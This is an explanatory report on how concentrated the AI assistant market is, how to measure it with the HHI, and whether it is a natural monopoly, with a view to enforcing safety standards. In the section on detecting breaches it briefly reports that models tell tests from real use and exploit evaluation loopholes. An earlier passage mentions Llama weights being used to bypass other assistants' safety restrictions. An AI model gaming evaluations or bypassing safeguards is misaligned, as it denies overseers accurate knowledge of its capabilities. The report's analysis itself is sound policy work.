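# Market structure of AI assistant providers and the enforcement of safety standards

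## What the market is and what enforcing a standard takes

An AI assistant is a general-purpose product that uses a large language model to converse with users or carry out tasks for them. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Examples of AI assistants include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A few companies supply most AI assistants.

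A provider is any company that offers an assistant to users, whether or not it trained the underlying model. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. A safety standard is a rule on testing, safeguards, security, release or reporting that its makers intend to bind several providers alike. Officials, researchers and the companies themselves disagree on whether the small number of providers makes such a standard easier or harder to enforce. The answer also matters for competition policy, because an official who thinks that few firms are easier to police has a reason to tolerate a merger that a competition authority would want to stop.

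### The layers of supply

Chips and cloud computing form the base of the market. Training a model, or running it for millions of users, takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Many developers rent this capacity from cloud companies. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti use 2024 figures to put Nvidia's share of the market for these chips at over 90%, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing at nearly three-quarters. Leaving either kind of supplier is hard, because Nvidia bundles its chips with CUDA, the software most programmers in the field rely on, and cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out.

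Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model that year, cost over $100 million to train. Gambacorta and Shreeti found more than 300 general-purpose models on the market, produced by only a handful of firms.

Open-weight models compete with the frontier developers' closed ones. Their makers publish the trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can run and alter the model. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023, free for research and commercial use. A developer cannot recall published weights or see what people do with them. Publishing weights can also affect other companies' products. Vipra and Korinek recount that programmers used the weights of Meta's first Llama model to construct attacks that bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, then Google's assistant.

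Assistants are the layer that users see. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, but a company can also build an assistant on another company's model. The language-learning company Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley both had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Assistants reach the public through phones, operating systems and popular apps. Mendes (2026) reports in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that the Siri app in iOS 27, Apple's phone software, opens with Apple's own assistant and lets users switch to ChatGPT. Apple therefore decides which assistant users see first, even when they can choose another company's.

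A firm may work on one of these layers or on several. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) mapped the 20 largest AI firms over a slightly different set of five layers (computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, supplies computing power and little else. Alphabet, Google's parent, works on most or all of the layers. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell little computing power or cloud capacity to others. Both are building their own capacity through partnerships and investment deals. The large US-listed firms in the sample worked on two layers each, on average, in the early 2000s and now work on three or four.

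The US-listed giants have also invested in other AI companies. In the most recent period that Frost and colleagues measured, they accounted for nearly 70% of all deals in the market for AI models. By 2023 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Alphabet in Anthropic. Counting company names therefore overstates how many independent actors an enforcer faces. The same rule can also affect two rivals quite differently. For instance, a limit on access to computing power would affect Alphabet as a seller and a smaller developer as a buyer.

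### Terms for the shape of a market

A market is concentrated when a few firms hold most of it and fragmented when supply is spread over many independent firms. The same industry can be concentrated in some parts and fragmented in others. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper on competition in generative AI, finds that the layers near the chips are more concentrated than those near the user.

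A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Suppose that training a model costs F and each answer costs c. One firm that answers Q questions spends F + cQ. Two firms that each train a comparable model and share the questions between them spend 2F + cQ, so the second firm adds F to the total cost without increasing the number of answers. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek saw a strong tendency toward natural monopoly in the market for the most advanced models and expected intense competition among less advanced ones. They added that the potential market might still be large enough to support more than one leading firm.

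A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The telephone is the standard example, because a phone is more useful when it can reach more people. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek judged network effects in AI models to be fairly minor. They described the main one as indirect, because conversations with users become training data, which can improve the product for everyone.

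Multi-homing means using several competing products at the same time, as when an iPhone owner moves between Siri and ChatGPT. According to *Contested Ground*, many business customers also multi-home. They are probably wary of being locked in to one supplier after earlier rounds of digital investment. Customers who multi-home can easily drop a provider, whether because it has broken a safety standard or because its safeguards are a nuisance.

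### Standards by law, by agreement and by contract

A law binds every firm it covers, including those that lobbied against it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, prohibited Amazon from training its Alexa voice assistant's algorithms on children's data that the company had improperly kept. That order enforced a privacy rule, and developers of frontier AI have fewer legal duties on safety. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

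Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going much further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, lists among them mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or release. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He published his first essay on the subject in September, and no new laws had followed by the start of December.

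An industry agreement binds the firms that join, for as long as they choose to stay. The leading example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The US government brokered it, but compliance is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (the maker of the assistant Grok) on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies are to set up in-house teams and engage outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January deadline. Each company thus hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, each large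 in at least one layer of the market, were not at the meeting.

Customers can also set standards through their contracts. A hospital that buys access to a model for answering patients' questions could require the provider to test each update on medical questions before release and to report failures within two days, with the right to leave if the provider did neither. Such a clause binds one provider to one customer. Terms like these become something like a common standard only when many buyers insist on them, or when one buyer is so large that every provider wants its business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which business customers want safer AI models because failures cost them money, and the provider invests in safety because it can then charge more for access.

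### Five jobs in enforcement

Whoever sets the standard, enforcing it involves five jobs: getting firms to adopt it, giving them reason to comply, detecting breaches, punishing them, and learning from incidents. The same number of firms may make one of these jobs easier and another harder.

A legislature can adopt a safety standard in a single act, but companies have to negotiate one with each other. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a document that explains how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Because each company picks its own terms, the 12 frameworks are far from a common standard, and agreeing on one becomes harder with each additional company.

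Meeting the standard takes money and time. A provider that skips a month of testing can release a month earlier, and it is more tempted to do so the more customers it might win from rivals in that month. Amodei's case for legislation rests on this problem. He welcomed the White House accord but argued, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports, that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If he is right, the arrangement is more likely to fail the more firms it depends on. Customers can have the opposite effect. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, stronger competition among the businesses that buy access generally raises investment in safety. That result assumes that the buyers are all alike, and it does not cover competition among the providers themselves.

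Detecting breaches has become harder for technical reasons unrelated to the number of firms. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. An inspector who sees only the finished product will also miss breaches that occur earlier, when a company trains a model or uses it internally. This is why Amodei's plan includes evaluators with the same access as employees. Few people have the skill to do that work, and every additional frontier developer needs a team of them.

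Punishing a provider depends on whether anyone can bear the consequences of doing so. An authority can fine a provider or block a release, and a customer can take its business elsewhere. Vipra and Korinek warn that a provider that withdraws access to a widely used model could make the businesses built on it unviable. A regulator that ordered the same model off the market would do the same damage and would know this beforehand, so its threat to do so is more credible when users can switch to another model.

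Learning from incidents requires someone to notice an event, report it, and persuade other firms to change what they do. A case from late 2026 comes close, although it involved a discovery rather than actual harm. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but Ya Libnan reports that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. Three days later the White House repeated the government's view that recent discoveries of this kind posed no immediate and widespread threat. In this case one company chose to disclose its finding, and outsiders responded within days. With dozens of providers, some without a security team or a contact in government, a similar finding could easily never leave the company that made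 it.

### Two views of what market structure does

Some people expect safety standards to be easier to enforce when there are few firms. Vipra and Korinek report an argument by AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. Inspectors have fewer systems to understand, an agreement needs fewer signatures, and each signatory can watch the others. Competitive pressure may also lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush out dangerous capabilities. On this view, a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition because it would give society time to catch up. A firm with most of the market also bears more of the losses from its own accidents.

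Events in September 2026 fit the view that a few companies can reach agreement more easily than fifty could. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's first call for oversight within hours. In the same week, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, cited Bloomberg in reporting that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Willingness to talk is still some way from a binding rule, though, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that fear of competition law may deter even willing firms. A small number of firms can also still race each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and describes a handful of companies fighting over market share and investors' money as a recipe for the worst outcomes.

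Others expect enforcement to be easier when there are many firms, since no single one is then too powerful to discipline. They worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Vipra and Korinek argue that concentration raises the stakes, which increases lobbying and leaves governments less able to enforce safety rules. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws on the tradition of Franklin Roosevelt's competition policy, which sought to keep private companies from gaining something like sovereign control over essential infrastructure. It proposes competing open-source, public and private paths of AI development as a check on corporate power.

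The same camp worries about single points of failure. If one model is used in hiring, customer service and manufacturing across the economy, an error in it appears in all of them at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares this with engineering, where designers duplicate critical components so that no single fault brings down the system, and with finance, where regulators have treated concentration among institutions as a source of fragility. The comparison holds only as far as the duplicates are independent. Assistants that run on the same developer's model share its faults, and even different models go offline together if they all run in one company's data centres and those fail.

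A safety standard can also change the market it governs. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot. Vipra and Korinek argued more generally in 2023 that compliance costs are largely fixed, so a heavy burden can entrench the largest firms. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, especially those that people can download and strip of their guardrails, and that exempting small firms would leave those models outside the standard.

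## How to measure concentration among AI assistants

Both views assume that a few firms dominate the supply of AI assistants. Checking this means choosing the market, choosing a unit to count, combining the firms' shares into an index, and seeing how that index has changed over time.

### Choosing the market

Competition authorities define a market by asking what customers would switch to. They imagine that one firm controls a whole group of products, such as all general-purpose assistants, and makes the terms slightly worse, for example by raising prices by 5%. If so many customers would leave that the firm's profit would fall, the group is too narrow, and the authority adds the products they would switch to. Many people use assistants free of charge, so the imagined change may have to be something like more advertising.

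AI has at least four candidate markets in which to measure concentration. Consumers choose among assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Companies buy subscriptions for their staff. Software developers pay for access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Frontier developers compete to train the most capable models, so computing power is a natural thing to measure in that market.

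An official enforcing a safety standard should measure concentration in the market that the standard covers. A rule on testing before training concerns frontier developers, however few people use their assistants. A rule on how chatbots talk to teenagers should also cover companion apps such as Character.AI. Its users are disproportionately under 25, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the AI policy team of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

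Market shares also vary by country. The marketing agency Momentic publishes monthly shares based on traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. Its *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 68.2% of web visits in the United Kingdom in September 2026, but only 43.5% in Italy, where Gemini was slightly ahead.

### Choosing what to count

The usual units are visits, users, revenue and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Counting visits gives more weight to people who return often. According to Momentic, ChatGPT had 61% of web visits among the three largest assistants in October 2026 but only 53% of unique visitors in September.

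Revenue counts only paying customers, so it would probably favour Claude. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites an estimate by the market-research firm Sensor Tower that 13% of Claude's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate among the major assistants. Tokens measure how much work the models do. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than a conversation does, so a few companies running agents could outweigh many ordinary users.

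The number of users is the right measure for a rule meant to protect individuals, but the number of tokens would be better for a rule on automated cyberattacks, because it shows where agents do most of their work.

### Computing the index

The standard index is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percentages:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add only 250 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

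The table works through Momentic's worldwide web-visit shares for October 2026.

| Assistant | Share of visits (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6 | 3,203.6 |
| Gemini | 24.7 | 610.1 |
| Claude | 11.7 | 136.9 |
| DeepSeek | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| Grok | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Perplexity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **HHI** | | **about 3,970** |

A market with two and a half equal firms would have the same index value. ChatGPT accounts for four-fifths of the index, while the four smallest assistants together add 17 points. Errors in the small shares therefore barely change the index, but an error of one percentage point in ChatGPT's share changes it by more than 100 points.

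Sensor Tower's figures for the end of May 2026 put the HHI between about 3,030 and 3,100. This is an estimate because Tech Newsday gives exact shares only for the top three assistants. ChatGPT's 46.4%, Gemini's 27.7% and Claude's 10.3% contribute 3,026 points. The other assistants hold the remaining 15.6%, each with less than 5%. They would add almost nothing if that share were split among very many products, and at most about 75 points if three assistants each had just under 5% and a fourth had the rest.

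Under the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. Both results are far above that threshold, and also above the 2,500 that the agencies had used since 2010. The agencies use the threshold to decide which mergers to presume harmful, so it was not designed to show whether a safety standard can be enforced.

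Two different markets can also have the same HHI. Italy's shares for September 2026 give about 3,960, almost the same as the worldwide score for October, but two assistants have about 44% of visits each in Italy, while one has more than half worldwide. An Italian regulator would need both assistants to comply, and could take either off the market and still leave a rival of about the same size.

### Business use and access for developers

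Reliable market share data are much scarcer outside the consumer market. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites survey data that put Anthropic at about a third of the business market, OpenAI at 25% and Google at about 20%. These three shares alone yield an HHI of at least 2,100, and the leader is different from the one in the consumer market.

The survey comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. If it overstates Anthropic's share and the true figure is 25%, the three leaders would contribute only 1,650 points, and whether the market crossed the 1,800-point threshold would depend on how the rest was divided. The evidence that business use is highly concentrated is therefore much weaker than the evidence that consumer use is.

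The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that market share data are difficult to obtain for models accessed through an API, so it uses other indicators. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and a place on it typically lasts only a few months.

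The number of firms sets only a lower limit on the HHI. A market with eight equal developers would score 1,250, below the US line, but if one of the eight had 60% of sales, the score would be at least 3,600. Although the market's technological leaders keep changing, the OECD still describes it as "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large firms dominate it.

### What the shares leave out

#### People who use several assistants

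Market shares show how use is divided among assistants, but not whether users already have an alternative. Suppose that ten people use ChatGPT and five of them also use Gemini. If each person is counted once for each assistant they use, ChatGPT has a two-thirds share and Gemini has one-third. The shares would be the same if the five Gemini users were different people who did not use ChatGPT. A regulator that suspended ChatGPT would leave five people without an assistant in the first case and ten in the second.

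Sensor Tower's shares probably include this kind of double counting. Dividing each leading assistant's monthly users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time, which looks like the sum of all the assistants' user counts. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would appear in that sum twice.

Many people use more than one AI assistant. According to Nolan, the app tracker Apptopia found that one in five AI users has more than one app. The OECD team removed duplicates from its count of web visitors, and *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that people who visit smaller chatbots almost always visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as well.

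#### Assistants inside other products

Counts of web visits omit much of the use of AI assistants. Similarweb's *Global Sector Trends on Generative AI* (2025) counts visits by web domain and leaves out API use and integrations. Much of Gemini's use is through Android, the Google app and Google's office software, and most of Copilot's use is in Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365. Momentic excludes Meta AI because it runs inside Meta's apps rather than on a separate site. It also excludes major Chinese assistants such as Doubao and Qwen.

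These gaps could make the index too high or too low. Doubling Gemini's October visits to allow for its uncounted use would lower the HHI from about 3,970 to 3,730, because Google's share would be closer to OpenAI's. Tripling them would return the index to about 3,970, but with Google in the lead.

Including the assistants that are missing altogether would lower the index if they were small. They would have to account for about a third of all use, spread thinly over many firms, to bring it below 1,800. Meta AI and Doubao are too large to fit that description. The finding of high concentration is therefore fairly safe, but the ranking of the two leaders is less certain.

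Even web traffic figures can mislead. Similarweb estimates traffic from a panel of internet users, data that websites share with it, and public information. In September and October 2026, Microsoft moved Copilot to a new web address. Visits to the old address fell by 52% in October, but Momentic counted visits to both addresses and found no change.

#### Shared models, clouds and owners

Separate brands may share a model. PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war* (2026) reports that Google and Apple announced a partnership in January 2026 that made Gemini models the foundation for Apple's AI features. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. A measure of concentration should group such products by the company that trains the model when the standard being enforced covers model testing, but count them separately when it covers age checks.

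The markets for AI chips and cloud computing, which assistants depend on, are concentrated too. The market shares that Gambacorta and Shreeti give imply an HHI above 8,100 for chips and at least about 1,800 for cloud computing.

Shareholdings also link the rivals. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have minority stakes in Anthropic. The ordinary HHI treats Gemini and Claude as fully independent, although Alphabet owns Gemini and part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

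If Alphabet controlled Anthropic completely, their two assistants would count as one firm with 36.4% of visits, and the HHI would rise by 2 × 24.7 × 11.7, or 578 points, to about 4,550. A stake that brings a share of the profits but no influence has a much smaller effect, which economists calculate by multiplying the two market shares together and then by the size of the stake. A 15% stake, for example, would add 0.15 × 24.7 × 11.7, or 43 points.

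The true figure lies between these two and depends on how much influence the investor has. That influence can come from contracts and voting rights as well as the size of the stake, so an enforcer should ask for the documents that set out those terms. A company that profits from a rival's success may also be slower to report that rival's breaches.

### The trend since January 2025

Press accounts differ on how dominant ChatGPT was in early 2025, although they all cite Similarweb. PPC Land puts its share at 86.6% in January 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) gives 75.7% for February 2025.

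The most likely explanation is that the Chinese assistant DeepSeek grew rapidly between the two readings. Its daily visits rose from 88,200 on 9 November 2024 to about 8.2 million on 25 January 2025, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* (2025). By February its share was 12.1% in Momentic's series. If DeepSeek took that share from all the other assistants in proportion to their size, ChatGPT's share would have fallen from 86.6% to about 76%, very close to the February reading.

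Goodwin's *ChatGPT leads on generative AI traffic share, but Google is rising* reports a Similarweb series with the same pattern. ChatGPT's share falls from 87.5% to 77.6% as DeepSeek's reaches 8.1%.

Smaller discrepancies probably come from which assistants each source counts. PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* (2026) describes a Similarweb dataset with an "Other" category. Momentic divides the total among only seven assistants, which makes each share slightly larger.

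In January 2025, ChatGPT's share alone implied an HHI of about 7,500. The table shows Momentic's shares from then on, and its last column is calculated from all seven assistants.

| Month | ChatGPT (%) | Gemini (%) | Claude (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 6,040 |
| May 2025 | 79.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 6,350 |
| October 2025 | 73.1 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 5,580 |
| January 2026 | 64.5 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 4,740 |
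| April 2026 | 54.7 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 3,840 |
| July 2026 | 55.3 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 3,920 |
| October 2026 | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 3,970 |

The index fell by almost half between January 2025 and April 2026, mostly after May 2025, as Gemini and then Claude gained share. It has risen slightly since April. ChatGPT's share was at its lowest in May 2026, when it stood at 53.7%. By September it had climbed back to 57.4%, but it lost a little ground in October.

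Apptopia's app data, reported by Nolan, confirm the earlier decline, with ChatGPT's share of the app market falling from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. The trackers agree much less about smaller assistants. Apptopia put Grok's share at 15.2% in January 2026, while Sensor Tower put it below 5% in May.

A market can be highly concentrated while its leader is losing share quickly. ChatGPT's share of web visits to the seven assistants fell by 16.5 points in the year from October 2025. Its own visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion a month, while combined visits to the seven grew by 27%. Yet a standard that bound only OpenAI and Google would have covered 87% of these visits at the start of that year and 81% at the end.

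## Testing whether AI assistants are a natural monopoly

ChatGPT's falling share may mean that the market is becoming more competitive, or one firm may still come to dominate it. If AI assistants are a natural monopoly, costs will favour a single supplier regardless of current market shares, and an official might do best to design a safety standard around that firm. Training a model is the most important cost, but a provider that builds its assistant on another company's model does not pay it directly. Even a monopoly in models could therefore leave users with dozens of assistant brands to choose from.

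### The cost test

Economists define a natural monopoly by a property of its costs called subadditivity. Write C(Q) for the lowest cost at which one firm can produce an output Q. Costs are subadditive at Q if

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂) + … + C(Qₖ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. Comparing one firm with two equal halves is not enough, because a lopsided split might turn out cheaper.

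The cost function from the earlier example, F + cQ for a model that costs F to train and c for each answer, always passes this test. If k firms each train a model, together they spend (k − 1)F more than a single firm would, however they divide the questions, so even a training cost of one dollar is enough to pass.

An industry can pass the test for natural monopoly with a fixed cost of only one dollar, so passing it is little guide to how much a second firm would waste. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and suggest that answering ChatGPT's users costs something like $5 billion. On those figures, a second firm that trained its own model would raise the total cost of serving the same users from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by 17%.

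Goldstein and Salib also point out that high fixed costs do not always mean that one firm can supply a market most cheaply. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The example fits data centres better than models. A trained model is a file, so its owner can serve more customers by copying it to another data centre, without paying the training cost F again.

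The test would fail only if the cost of each answer rose with the firm's own size. Adding a term dQ² to the cost function has this effect, and one firm is then cheaper than two equal firms only while dQ²/2 is less than F. A chip shortage that raised the price equally for every buyer would not produce such a term.

### How many firms fit in the market

If the market passes the test, one firm could serve everyone at the lowest total cost. Rivals may still enter, because each considers its own revenue and costs and ignores how much its entry adds to the industry's total cost. Whether entry is profitable depends on how the firms compete.

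Suppose two firms sell identical products and compete only on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. Each undercuts the other until the price falls to marginal cost, and neither recovers what it spent on training. A second firm that expects this outcome will not enter, so the market ends up with one supplier.

The outcome is different if firms compete on quantity. Each decides how much to supply, for example by choosing how many chips to install, and the price settles where customers buy it all. Let customers spend a constant total S a year, so that the price is S/Q. With N identical firms, where N is at least two, each firm's best choice leads to a price of

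p = cN/(N − 1)

Each firm then has revenue of S/N and running costs of (S/N)(1 − 1/N), which leaves S/N² to pay for training. Firms keep entering as long as S/N² covers the training cost, F, so the market supports about √(S/F) firms, rounded down.

The table gives some examples. All the figures are illustrative, with S and F in billions of dollars a year.

| Total spending S | Fixed cost F | Firms that fit | Price | HHI |
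|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 1.25c | 2,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 2c | 5,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 1.11c | 1,000 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 1.25c | 2,000 |

In the top row, five firms spend a total of $20 billion a year on training, when one firm would need only $4 billion. The market therefore meets the test for a natural monopoly, even though it can support five firms. The number of firms grows slowly because each entrant takes customers from the others and lowers the price, so customer spending must quadruple before the market can support twice as many firms.

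### When firms choose their own fixed costs

The third row assumes that training still costs $4 billion after the market has quadrupled. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why fixed costs often rise as a market grows. A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest workable plant. Sutton called others, such as advertising and research, endogenous sunk costs because firms choose how much to spend on them, and spending more wins customers from rivals.

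As a market grows, customers become more valuable to win, so firms spend more. If F rises in step with S, the ratio S/F stays the same and no new firms enter. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the market is four times as large but still has five suppliers. If F rises faster than S, some firms have to leave.

Training costs are endogenous in this sense, because a developer decides how large a training run to pay for. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If F tripled each year while S only doubled, a market with room for five firms would have room for three after two years. Korinek and Vipra write that rising costs are quickly shrinking the number of firms a market of a given size can support, but that the market is growing too, and they leave open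 whether costs or the market will grow faster.

Forecasting with the formula requires a value for F, and published estimates differ widely. Korinek and Vipra (2024) put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million in a draft circulated that spring, but their November version gives $130 million for the computing power used to train Gemini Ultra. Part of the gap may come from what each estimate includes, but using the lower figure instead of the higher one more than doubles the number of firms the formula predicts.

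### The case for a natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek made their case in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. Besides the fixed cost of training, they pointed to economies of scope, meaning that one firm can supply several services more cheaply than separate firms could. The same language model can plan a holiday and find errors in code. They also thought early entrants had an advantage in getting scarce inputs. A newcomer would have to hire some of its engineers from the leaders and probably pay them more to join a company that was behind.

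Copying the leaders looked difficult at the time. OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and design of their best models. Researchers at Stanford had trained a small model called Alpaca on ChatGPT's answers, but Vipra and Korinek cited later work showing that such imitations matched the original on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. Vipra and Korinek concluded that a single producer would in principle be most efficient but would have a great deal of market power.

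In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND assessed the market for foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) against five criteria: a homogeneous product, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. They adapted general criteria for natural monopoly to the way developers produce these models, then applied them to the market at the time.

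The study treats computing power for training, training data, and research and development as fixed costs, and predicts that integration between large developers and owners of computing power will raise barriers to entry. It treats the computing power used to answer users' questions as a less significant, variable cost. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, however, answering ChatGPT users' questions costs about five times as much as training the model, so it is no longer the less significant cost. This does not change the result of the subadditivity test, but it makes duplicate training a smaller part of the industry's total cost.

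It is also doubtful that assistants meet the criterion of a homogeneous product. Goldstein and Salib note that some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one assistant may be better at code while another is better at mathematics. Customers with such preferences may pay for both assistants. These differences also protect firms from the price war in the Bertrand example, because a small price cut no longer wins every customer.

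### What changed after GPT-4 lost its lead

By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users compare two models' answers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* had put the number at 14 a month earlier. Korinek and Vipra calculated that users would prefer OpenAI's top model to Google's only about 55% of the time. They took the rise of Elon Musk's xAI to third place within 17 months of its founding as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

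Korinek and Vipra revised their conclusion to match. Their 2024 paper describes fierce competition instead of a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, and says that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future". *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025.

Korinek and Vipra still had some concern about monopoly. The leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which is close to Bertrand competition, and firms cannot fund training that way for long. They compare the situation with the early years of digital platforms, when many firms entered and lost money until a shake-out left one or a few. They think rising costs had already contributed to the fate of three smaller developers, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI. In March 2024, for instance, Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most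 of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

Low prices are weak evidence against a natural monopoly. They show that firms are competing now, but they would also be expected shortly before some firms leave the market. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers run at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. If they are right, a developer could survive by cutting that spending, but such cuts would not save a developer whose prices were too low to cover the cost of its last model.

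### The argument from fast following

Goldstein and Salib accept that training the best model in the world is extremely expensive, but argue that this barely matters because a company can train an equally good model six months later for far less. Developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen regularly publish open-weight models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. The leading developer can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

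Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why followers can keep up. One is that training methods improve. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Goldstein and Salib compare this with railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, a competitor could soon have built a second line cheaply, and the waste from duplicating the first would have become insignificant.

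The other reason is that performance rises with training compute according to a power law with a small exponent. Goldstein and Salib write that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousand times as much, performance is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 79% of its performance. Customers may accept 79% for drafting emails but not for an agent that has to complete a long task without a mistake.

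Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model. OpenAI reported spending more than $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's methods.

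The example shows that the cost of an older capability can fall sharply, but not that a follower can match the leader cheaply after six months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the two models were released about 21 months apart. If costs halve every eight months, a developer that waits six months still pays 59% of the original cost, and a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months. A follower that stays only six months behind on a small budget must be accepting somewhat lower performance or learning from what the leader has already discovered.

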